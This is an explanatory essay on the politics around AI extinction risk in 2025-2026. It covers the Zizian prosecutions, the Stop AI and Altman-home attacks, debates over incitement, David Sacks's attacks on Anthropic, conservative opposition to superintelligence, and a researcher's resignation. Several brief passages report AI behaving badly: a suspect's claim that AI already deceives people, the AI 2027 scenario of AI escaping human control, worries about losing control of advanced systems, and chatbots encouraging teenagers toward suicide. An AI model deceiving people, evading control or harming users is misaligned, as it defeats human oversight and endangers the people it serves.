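In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko with her parents' murder. They allege that she was in the house and arranged the killings, but do not claim to know who fired. The district attorney acknowledged that they had no "smoking gun" and that it was hard to speculate about the motive. Zajko has denied killing her parents, and in an earlier court filing she suggested that her father might have shot her mother and then himself.

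In California, Maximilian Snyder has pleaded not guilty to killing Lind, and Leatham and Dao are awaiting trial over the 2022 attack. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail early that year. One was Daniel Blank, whom Maryland police had arrested with LaSota and Zajko on gun, drug and trespassing charges.

LaSota herself faces no homicide charge. Federal prosecutors in Maryland accuse her of being an armed fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. AP reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered a review of whether she was mentally fit for trial. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would represent herself.

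### Three versions of the group

National newspapers put AI first in the headlines of their long features. The Guardian's headline, in March 2025, began "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future", and one in the New York Times that July began "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I." Both then mentioned the killings, so someone who read only the headline might think the Zizians had killed to stop AI.

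Court and crime reporters gave AI less prominence. An Associated Press report carried by WHYY listed AI last among the group's radical beliefs, after veganism, animal rights and gender identity. One of the first investigations, Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025), described a "vegan Sith" ideology, a reference to the villains of Star Wars. The Independent opened with Leatham shouting in a courthouse that any death in custody would be murder. The difference is probably that court reporters mainly need the charges, while feature writers have to explain how clever people ended up in such trouble, and AI gives them an idea that readers already care about.

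Right-wing outlets put gender identity first. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) called the group a "transgender death-obsessed cult". The conservative site Twitchy covered the charges against Zajko in Brett T.'s *Member of Trans Death Cult the Zizians Charged in Execution-Style Murders* (2026). The headline doesn't mention AI, though the page's search keywords end with "AI-obsessed cult". The activist journalist Andy Ngo published a book about the group with "Trans Death Cult" in its title. In Blaze Media's *Andy Ngo exposes the Zizians* (2026), he says that "trans ideology was very central" to how members became radicals, and the article's summary lists "apocalyptic AI beliefs" between veganism and gender. Ngo counts eight deaths, while most reporters count six.

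Ngo also wrongly says that the story was "kryptonite" to the mainstream media because of the transgender angle. Besides the features in the Guardian and the Times, the Associated Press published a detailed article on the six deaths in February 2025, one day before the arrests in Maryland. The state trooper who made the arrests testified that the news coverage had increased his suspicions.

When rationalists discuss the Zizians, they tend to begin with their own warnings. In February 2023, nearly two years before the Vermont shooting, a LessWrong post titled "A community alert about Ziz" warned readers about LaSota, and an anonymous website from the same year described her circle as a cult. These warnings are good evidence that the community had turned against the group before the national press took an interest. But rationalists had also taught LaSota and given her an audience. Anna Salamon,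 a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, said in 2025 that in hindsight the center had been creating the conditions for a cult. Ozy Brennan, who had defended effective altruists against Torres, wrote another essay for Asterisk that year on why there were so many rationalist cults. Brennan used the Zizians as a leading example and thought such groups had become dangerous through isolation combined with the belief that the fate of the world depended on their own small group.

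### Was AI a motive?

None of the motives alleged in court has much to do with AI. The tenants who attacked Lind in 2022 were facing eviction. Prosecutors think Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying, Open Vallejo reported (Hopkins, 2025). The prosecutor in Pennsylvania could not name a motive for the Zajko murders, and Maland died because he pulled over a car. No victim worked on AI, and nobody left a demand about it.

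AI matters more in explaining how the group formed. Worry about AI brought LaSota to Berkeley, where she met some of the others. She also took an idea from rationalist decision theory, that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences, because people who are known to give in attract more threats. Somebody who lived by that rule might well turn an eviction or a traffic stop into a fight. The rule is not specific to AI, however, and most people who learned the theory have never attacked anyone.

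The clearest effect in Washington was on the death penalty. The Trump administration cited Maland's killing when it lifted a moratorium on federal executions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney for ‘Zizian’ ringleader accuses DOJ of misgendering client*. Conservative writers could have used the murders by former rationalists to discredit AI-risk advocates, but they mostly used them to attack transgender people, which probably spared the advocates some damage on the right. Readers of the Guardian and the Times had more reason to connect the killings with fear of AI.

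### The missing co-founder of Stop AI

Stop AI is a small protest group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. One of its founders, Sam Kirchner, was 27 and had committed to nonviolence, but he grew angry that the group was achieving so little. In November 2025 he disagreed with other members about the message for a protest, tried to get access to the group's money and beat up its leader, Matthew Hall. He told Hall that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me" and disappeared.

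Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, drawing on an article in The Atlantic, reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill people at OpenAI. The company locked down its offices. Other members of Stop AI doubted he was dangerous and worried more about his health. They may have been right, since the threats reached the public secondhand and Futurism's article describes no attack on OpenAI.

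Futurism's article goes on to call the Zizians "a more extreme example of an AI skeptic group", but says the killings have nothing to do with AI. The same paragraph then mentions PauseAI, which campaigns peacefully for a halt to the most advanced AI development. A reader who had never heard of PauseAI would first encounter it in a list with a missing man and a supposed murder cult, which could hurt its reputation even if the writer wasn't hostile.

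Émile Torres, who knew Kirchner, told The Atlantic that they feared some people in AI safety would turn violent. Torres thought apocalyptic beliefs could draw even someone sincerely committed to nonviolence toward thinking that any measure might be justified. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, so this argument is harder to dismiss as industry propaganda than most versions of it.

### The attacks on Altman's home

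At about four in the morning on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and booked him on suspicion of attempted murder, arson and possessing or making an incendiary device. On April 12 a car stopped outside the same house and a person inside it apparently fired a shot. Police arrested Amanda Tom and Muhamad Tarik Hussein on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. Nobody was hurt either time. When the arrests were reported, all three were suspects and investigators had not confirmed a motive for the firebombing.

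Only Moreno-Gama has a known connection with fears of extinction. Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, drew on the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting about his newsletter and his messages on Discord, a chat service. He had written that AI systems were already deceiving people and that their development was "a race to the grave". On PauseAI's public Discord server he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He also wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." If he did throw the bottle, it is reasonable to think these beliefs contributed. No similar evidence has emerged about Tom and Hussein, and the offense police suspected them of does not imply that they were targeting Altman.

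*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, nevertheless treats all three as followers of the doomers. It blames a coalition of effective altruists and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Center for AI Safety (whose name it gets wrong) and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also blamed "doomer" rhetoric.

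PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its server about two years earlier and posted roughly 34 messages, but had no formal role. It condemned the attack and "all forms of violence". Stop AI denied any involvement. Altman's reply was more generous to his critics than Lehane's. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

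Jasmine Sun, a technology writer, saw the attacks mainly as part of a wider anger at billionaires. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), she noted that most AI safety thinkers, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the firebombing, but Instagram users reacted differently. She compared the firebombing with the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which did not depend on any theory about extinction, and with the shots fired at the home of an Indiana councilman, where the attacker left a note opposing data centers. Moreno-Gama's writing partly supports her view. He called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "almost nothing like you", which sounds like populism as well as fear of superintelligence.

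A reader's comment below The Dossier's article gives her more support. The reader stopped short of endorsing firebombs but claimed to understand "COMPLETELY" why people felt threatened. The reader was worried about digital IDs, surveillance and pandemic restrictions, and none of these worries came from Yudkowsky.

### Does predicting extinction incite violence?

According to the Dossier, AI-risk advocates say that AI may kill everyone, and many of them are utilitarians, who judge acts by their results and so think a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. The article concludes that, by this logic, a consistent believer should turn to violence if petitions fail and the companies keep building. It accepts that the leaders' condemnations are sincere, but says that they have never explained what should happen if democracy proves too slow.

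The argument leaves out whether violence would work. Suppose that an attack on an executive lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, because it delays one company, and raises it by 0.2 points, because it discredits the people asking for a treaty. The attack then raises the chance of extinction by a net 0.1 points, and the worse extinction would be, the stronger the reason not to attack. An attack probably wouldn't even produce the 0.1-point reduction, because OpenAI would replace a dead chief executive, and Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on.

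This does not fully solve the problem. For a strict utilitarian who is convinced that an attack would help even slightly, the size of the catastrophe will outweigh the wrong of killing a person, and there is no obvious limit on the harm they could justify. Critics found the same flaw in Sam Bankman-Fried's reasoning. The usual protection is a firm rule against doing harm for the greater good, combined with suspicion of any calculation that seems to justify an exception. William MacAskill had given that advice before FTX collapsed. Many people who fear AI are not utilitarians and think murder is wrong whatever it achieves.

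The leaders have also said what should be done instead if companies will not stop. In a 2023 essay in Time, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the most powerful training runs, which governments would enforce even if that meant bombing data centers that broke it. He has since argued that lawless attacks by individuals would not stop AI. A hasty reader could miss the distinction between a state enforcing a treaty and an individual's gasoline attack, and critics have quoted the passage about airstrikes ever since.

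None of this comes close to incitement under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government may punish a speaker for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A forecast that AI will kill everyone in some future year meets neither condition. The Dossier makes a moral charge, that the forecasters should have expected some listener to act.

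An obvious reply to this charge is that it would rule out any grave warning. Physicists who warned of nuclear war and scientists who warn about climate change also told people that millions might die. Opponents of abortion believe it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year in the United States, and a few have murdered doctors over it, but hardly anyone thinks the rest must therefore keep quiet. If a danger is real, silence can lead to far more deaths than a warning does. The charge would also apply to Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so it is odd for his company's spokesman to make it.

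The reply is right about forecasts but less convincing about tone. People can say that superintelligence might kill everyone without calling its builders murderers. Sun did not hold AI safety writing responsible for the attacks, but she called violence "an expected consequence", especially of the more inflammatory rhetoric. That seems fair, and it is a reason to describe the executives as making a terrible mistake rather than as murderers. The same caution applies equally to critics who think the extinction risk is nonsense and call the executives fascists.

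The number of attacks is weak evidence about whether warnings of AI risk lead to violence. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill them, and one has been accused of attacking Altman because he believed it. If the message moves even one listener in ten million to violence, it causes some violence, but someone that prone to violence might have attacked for another reason if he had never heard it.

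### How extremists affect moderates

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extremists on its moderates the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if moderates look more reasonable by comparison, so that politicians and donors prefer to deal with them, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its extremists do.

The idea owes much to Herbert Haines, whose "Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights" (1984) tracked the income of the main civil rights organizations through the 1950s and 1960s. Outside donors gave more to the moderate groups as Black radicals became more prominent and riots spread. But the same unrest may have hurt the moderates politically. In "Agenda Seeding" (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans in the 1968 election by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, perhaps enough to elect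 Richard Nixon. Nonviolent protests had tended to help the Democrats.

Recent studies are more encouraging for moderates. "Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions" (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which nearly 2,800 people read about animal rights or climate groups. A moderate group won more support when participants also read about a faction with radical tactics, because the moderate group then seemed less extreme. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. This result is a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign who heard about the blockade.

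Riots are a closer comparison to firebombing a house than blocking a motorway is. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) studied riots that broke out in Barcelona while a survey was under way. Support for the 15-M protest movement was about 12 points lower among people interviewed after the riots, and it fell most among people outside the movement's core supporters. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns against governments over a century. Campaigns with an armed group on the same side were not consistently more or less likely to succeed, but they tended to have lower public participation, and large campaigns succeed more often.

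On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades may help PauseAI, while an attack on someone's home probably hurts both groups. The damage would be greater if people confused the suspect with PauseAI, and his 34 messages on its server make that mistake easier. The Zizians hardly count as a radical flank, because they never made a demand about AI that PauseAI could seem to be making by milder means.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI. If there was a negative effect, it did not deter Bernie Sanders, who is very easy to distinguish from Moreno-Gama and proposed his ban five months after the firebombing.

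## The right: David Sacks and the conservative opponents of superintelligence

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, "doomer" was mostly an insult that people in technology used about one another. Over the following year, his advisers told Republicans that the people warning about AI were Democrats or worked for Democrats, with Anthropic as their favorite example. Meanwhile, other prominent conservatives came to fear superintelligence for reasons of their own, and some publicly opposed the advisers.

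### From Paris to "committed leftists"

Vice President JD Vance set the tone at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). He was mainly criticizing European regulators and large companies, and he did not call people worried about AI safety left-wing. He suggested that when a big company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes him as saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

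Vance knew some of the rationalists' work. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander in which AI escapes human control within a few years. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump appointed as his AI and cryptocurrency czar, once worried about advanced AI himself. In 2024 he called artificial general intelligence "a potential successor species" and found it unsettling that OpenAI had made building it a mission. A year later, when Barack Obama shared a newspaper article about AI and white-collar jobs, Sacks told Republicans that this was part of an "influence operation" by effective altruist billionaires who had long funded "left-wing causes and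 Trump hatred". He called their network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". But the article was about unemployment, and Obama had asked only for a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms, so Sacks was already applying the accusation well beyond people who fear extinction.

David Sacks had several reasons to target Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, and the company hired three people from the Biden administration. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, summarized a Wall Street Journal profile in which sources said that Sacks took the hires as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda. Sacks counted the company among the "AI doomers" he blamed for slowing progress. Amodei told the Journal that the company's aims had nothing to do with being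 "woke" or anti-"woke".

Sacks broke openly with Anthropic on October 14, 2025, after Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". His complaint was about business and politics. He did not use the fact that Clark's essay had started as a talk at Lighthaven, the rationalists' headquarters in Berkeley, though Cade Metz had published his article about the "temple" there only two months earlier.

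Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and added that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), Krishnan also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to sneak in laws for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, an investor and major Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". His support probably didn't help Anthropic with Republicans. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word.

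By early 2026 Sacks was counting Amodei among the "committed leftists" and "doomers", according to the columnist John Herrman in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026). Herrman thought debates among researchers and rationalists were being forced into a partisan frame that did not fit them. In this frame Amodei is a liberal and Musk is a MAGA accelerationist, although both run companies that spend as much as they can raise and are racing to build the same thing.

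### Anthropic's replies

Amodei responded to Sacks's October post a week later with a statement that quoted Vance approvingly and listed what Anthropic had in common with the administration. The company had a $200 million defense contract, had praised Trump's AI plan and had former senior Trump officials on its advisory council. To answer the accusation of political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors'.

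The reply was persuasive on regulatory capture. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. A company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic might still gain a little, because it had published such protocols before the law required them, but OpenAI and Google had also done so.

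Anthropic was not the main cause of state regulation either. Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that Sacks worried aloud at Davos in January 2026 about "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Most state AI bills deal with matters such as deepfakes, automated hiring and chatbots for children, and legislators would have written them even if Anthropic had never been founded.

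Amodei's statement mentioned neither extinction nor effective altruism. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that the company had not changed its positions but the quarrel was forcing it into damage control. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic, pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". If the attacks made Amodei more cautious in public, the effect was brief, as he published a long essay about the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026.

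Sacks could also argue on the merits. In August 2025 he declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported for Fortune in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. He said the doomers had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave all the others behind, but the leading models were still close together. This is a fair point against anyone who had predicted a runaway leader by then. But it is little evidence about later models, and several superintelligences that nobody can control are not obviously safer than one. A year later, when he was no longer czar, he raised a question about regulation that people can debate without asking who is an effective altruist. He complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei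 wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made his broadest accusation in November 2025, when he claimed that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has spent $1 billion persuading them to (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She called the result "top down" rather than a grassroots movement, and her essay on the media's blind spot had asked reporters to disclose these donors.

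In March 2026 Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". The post got nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

The links are real. Effective altruist donors paid for research centers, some people from those centers joined Biden's government, and some of Biden's officials later joined Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested. Benjamin Buchanan followed nearly this whole path, going from Georgetown to Biden's White House and then advising Anthropic. The company also hired Tarun Chhabra, from Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. A Republican who knew only these facts would reasonably wonder whether the company favored Democrats.

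Sacks left out people who don't fit his theory. Semafor had reported that Anthropic's policy staff also included Republicans. More importantly, Anthropic builds some of the most powerful AI in the world, which activists at PauseAI and Stop AI want to prevent. Many AI-risk advocates think the company has sold out. Anyone who puts Anthropic and its fiercest critics in one complex has to explain why the donors would pay both to build the technology and to ban it.

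The $1 billion is also a poor measure of spending on propaganda, because Weiss-Blatt was counting money for studying or reducing existential risk, some of which went to technical research. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and thought AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth.

As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and only 39% of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI. But the same survey put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands, where donors had spent far less on persuasion, at 36%. American optimism had also risen about four points since 2022, while the supposed campaign was growing. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally, so American donors are unlikely to be the cause.

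Matthew Adelstein, the student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gave Roytburg probably the best objection. Most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", he said. Those fears are about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people would presumably be more afraid of extinction.

Sacks had financial interests too. That November, the New York Times reported that he and his firm still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. His theory remained useful to the White House after he left his post. When Trump called fears of AI a hoax in September 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) noted that he was building on a story already popular among his Silicon Valley allies.

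### "Woke" and "defective altruism" at the Pentagon

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth and other officials had been calling the company's position "woke AI". Experts told NPR that the phrase was ill-defined and that officials seemed to apply it to any safety protection, as well as to the perceived liberal bias of chatbots (Michigan Public, *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns*, 2026).

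Gizmodo reported that on February 27 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" full of "leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which would stop military contractors from doing business with it. He accused Amodei of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called the company's terms of service "defective altruism".

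Neither of Anthropic's limits came from the rationalists. Civil libertarians have opposed mass surveillance for decades, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that current systems were not reliable enough. Hegseth seems to have accused Anthropic of altruism because it refused to allow "all lawful uses". OpenAI had also taken money from Open Philanthropy, and its founders had also warned that AI might destroy humanity, but it agreed to those terms and Hegseth did not make the same accusation against it.

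Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco, reached a compatible conclusion about the government's motive. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in March she blocked the government's measures as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing them, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that in a separate case in September, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon and accepted its national security reasons for excluding Claude.

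Effective altruists disagreed about what Hegseth's attack meant for them. In *Department of War*, an online discussion of his post, one said they had "never been more proud" of the movement. Another warned that it had "a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum" and that defiant comments were making it worse. The warning plausibly describes how officials see the movement. But in 2022 few Americans could say what effective altruism was, so many Republican voters may have first encountered the term in a post accusing its followers of endangering American troops.

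### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism conference

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that the government should shut down the development of superintelligence. The audience was very friendly to Trump. About 1,200 people had registered, many of them administration staff, and the speakers that year included the director of national intelligence, Trump's budget director and several Republican senators. Vance had made his name partly through speeches at earlier conferences in the series.

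Miller has spent years among effective altruists, and he began with their argument. He said that AI companies grow their systems from data without understanding how they work, and that a superintelligence nobody understands might exterminate humanity. He put his p(doom) at well over 50%. But he had noticed that many people are "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because it seems too speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if everyone survived.

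Miller thought that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area programmers. Machines would take every job, leaving husbands unable to support their families and everyone dependent on welfare that AI companies might one day stop funding. Young people used to perfect artificial lovers would not settle for a human spouse. He compared the machines to immigrants who would never assimilate and could copy themselves by the billion, and asked why an administration so worried about the border was "giddy with delight" about them.

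Miller's last argument was religious. He told the conference that superintelligence was a "false god" and that its builders had replaced Christianity and Judaism with a "trendy millenarian cult", whose members included rationalists, venture capitalists and accelerationists. Émile Torres, who has little else in common with Miller, had grouped the same people together from the left. Miller's version is just as unfair to Yudkowsky, whose main demand Miller shares. But by presenting the rationalists as part of the problem, Miller could take their conclusion to an audience that would have disliked them.

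A reader of the published text asked whether Miller, who had long been an atheist, shared the religious fears he appealed to. Miller replied that he now considered himself agnostic and had no objection to modest genetic selection for health or intelligence. He added that too many people in AI safety dismissed religion and so could not reach believers. He evidently tailored some of the argument to his audience, but he seems sincere in opposing the replacement of humanity with machines. A Christian's objection to worshipping a machine also does not depend on whether Miller shares the faith.

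The hardest objection for Miller was China. Sacks describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Miller said that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban once both realized it. If each government believes that building superintelligence means losing everything, whoever builds it, then building it is the worst choice whatever the other side does, and an agreement to stop would need almost no enforcement. But if one government believes it has even a fair chance of controlling the machine, it has a reason to cheat, and the ban needs inspectors and penalties, which Miller also wanted. His disagreement with Sacks is therefore mainly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

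He ended by asking for a campaign to treat AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". This was seven months before somebody firebombed Sam Altman's house. Here someone on the right was attacking individuals much more harshly than most AI-risk advocates do.

### Bannon, Hawley and the October statement

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, did more than anyone to bring these fears to the president's base. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's program, *War Room*, interviewed Miller after the talk. Allen also interviewed Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wrote a book with Yudkowsky about why they think superintelligence would kill everyone. Bannon's listeners could hear the rationalists' case from a leading rationalist on a program hostile to Silicon Valley.

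Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, came to AI through his long campaign against Big Tech. At the same conference as Miller, he attacked transhumanism and warned that AI would put Americans out of work. Two weeks later he chaired a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had encouraged their teenage sons to kill themselves. He then introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Another of their bills would require developers to let the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems before release, including for the risk that people could lose control of them. AI safety researchers had been asking for tests like these for years, but Hawley came to support them through his concerns about children and jobs.

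Conservative opposition to superintelligence also came from religious leaders. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both Trump supporters, wrote to him that they supported useful AI tools but opposed machines smarter than humans that nobody could control. They praised the warnings of Pope Leo XIV, whom Miller also cited.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The institute is one of the organizations Weiss-Blatt had complained about, so Bannon was signing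 a statement from a group at the center of the complex Sacks alleges. The statement is short and gives almost no reasons, which is probably why Beck and Rice could both accept it.

The conservatives' reasons might eventually divide them from the rationalists. In principle a breakthrough in alignment could satisfy Yudkowsky, but it would not satisfy somebody who thinks an obedient superintelligence would still destroy marriage and the dignity of work. For now this makes no practical difference, since both want governments to stop the companies.

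### Did the label decide votes?

The fight over state AI laws is the best available test of whether Sacks had persuaded Republicans in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws in this way is called preemption, but the clause included no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the clause, and by then Sacks and his podcast co-hosts were accusing the company and effective altruists of trying to put AI under government control. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

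The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The outcome was decided the night before, when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some child safety laws. She said the clause could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". By creators she meant people like Nashville's musicians, whose voices Tennessee had protected from AI imitation. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected, in defense of their states' right to make laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House without noticing the clause, came closest to the rationalists' worry when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

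There is no sign that Republican senators hesitated to vote with the people Sacks was denouncing, which suggests that the word "doomer" had little influence on them. But his campaign had not yet reached its height, so the second attempt at preemption, that autumn, is a better test. By then Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and blamed a billion-dollar complex for public distrust. Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard and warned that states were producing "Woke AI". House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December because too many members of both parties objected, despite Sacks's campaign and Trump's request.

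Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. The order said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A leaked draft had attacked California's SB 53 for relying on speculation about catastrophe. The signed version instead singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Trump said might force AI to give false answers. The change suggests that "woke" was a more useful charge than "doomer". The order also said that the federal law Trump wanted should leave state child safety laws alone, a concession to the objection that had defeated the moratorium in July.

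Bannon said Sacks had misled the president. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that an executive order could not override state laws, and he kept calling for limits on AI and data centers.

These votes were about the powers of states, which a senator can defend without believing that superintelligence is dangerous. Some of the 99 senators might still fear being called doomers if they had to vote on Hawley's testing bill. The administration also had more direct ways to influence Republicans, which did not require calling anyone a doomer. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was categorically opposed to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. It called the bill unfixable and contrary to the president's agenda, and the bill stalled.

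## Jacob Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax" posts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted on X accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Six days after the post, Donald Trump told his followers that fears of AI destroying humanity were a hoax.

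Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a large model acquires most of its abilities. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic about four months before he quit. His work made models more powerful, whereas Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, who had left OpenAI and Anthropic respectively with similar warnings, had been trying to make them safe. Coxon said many OpenAI employees had not grasped where their work might lead. He said Anthropic's employees had grasped this but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to act responsibly. He raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models if companies and governments could not agree to slow down.

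Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. He thought the danger from the models already on sale was low.

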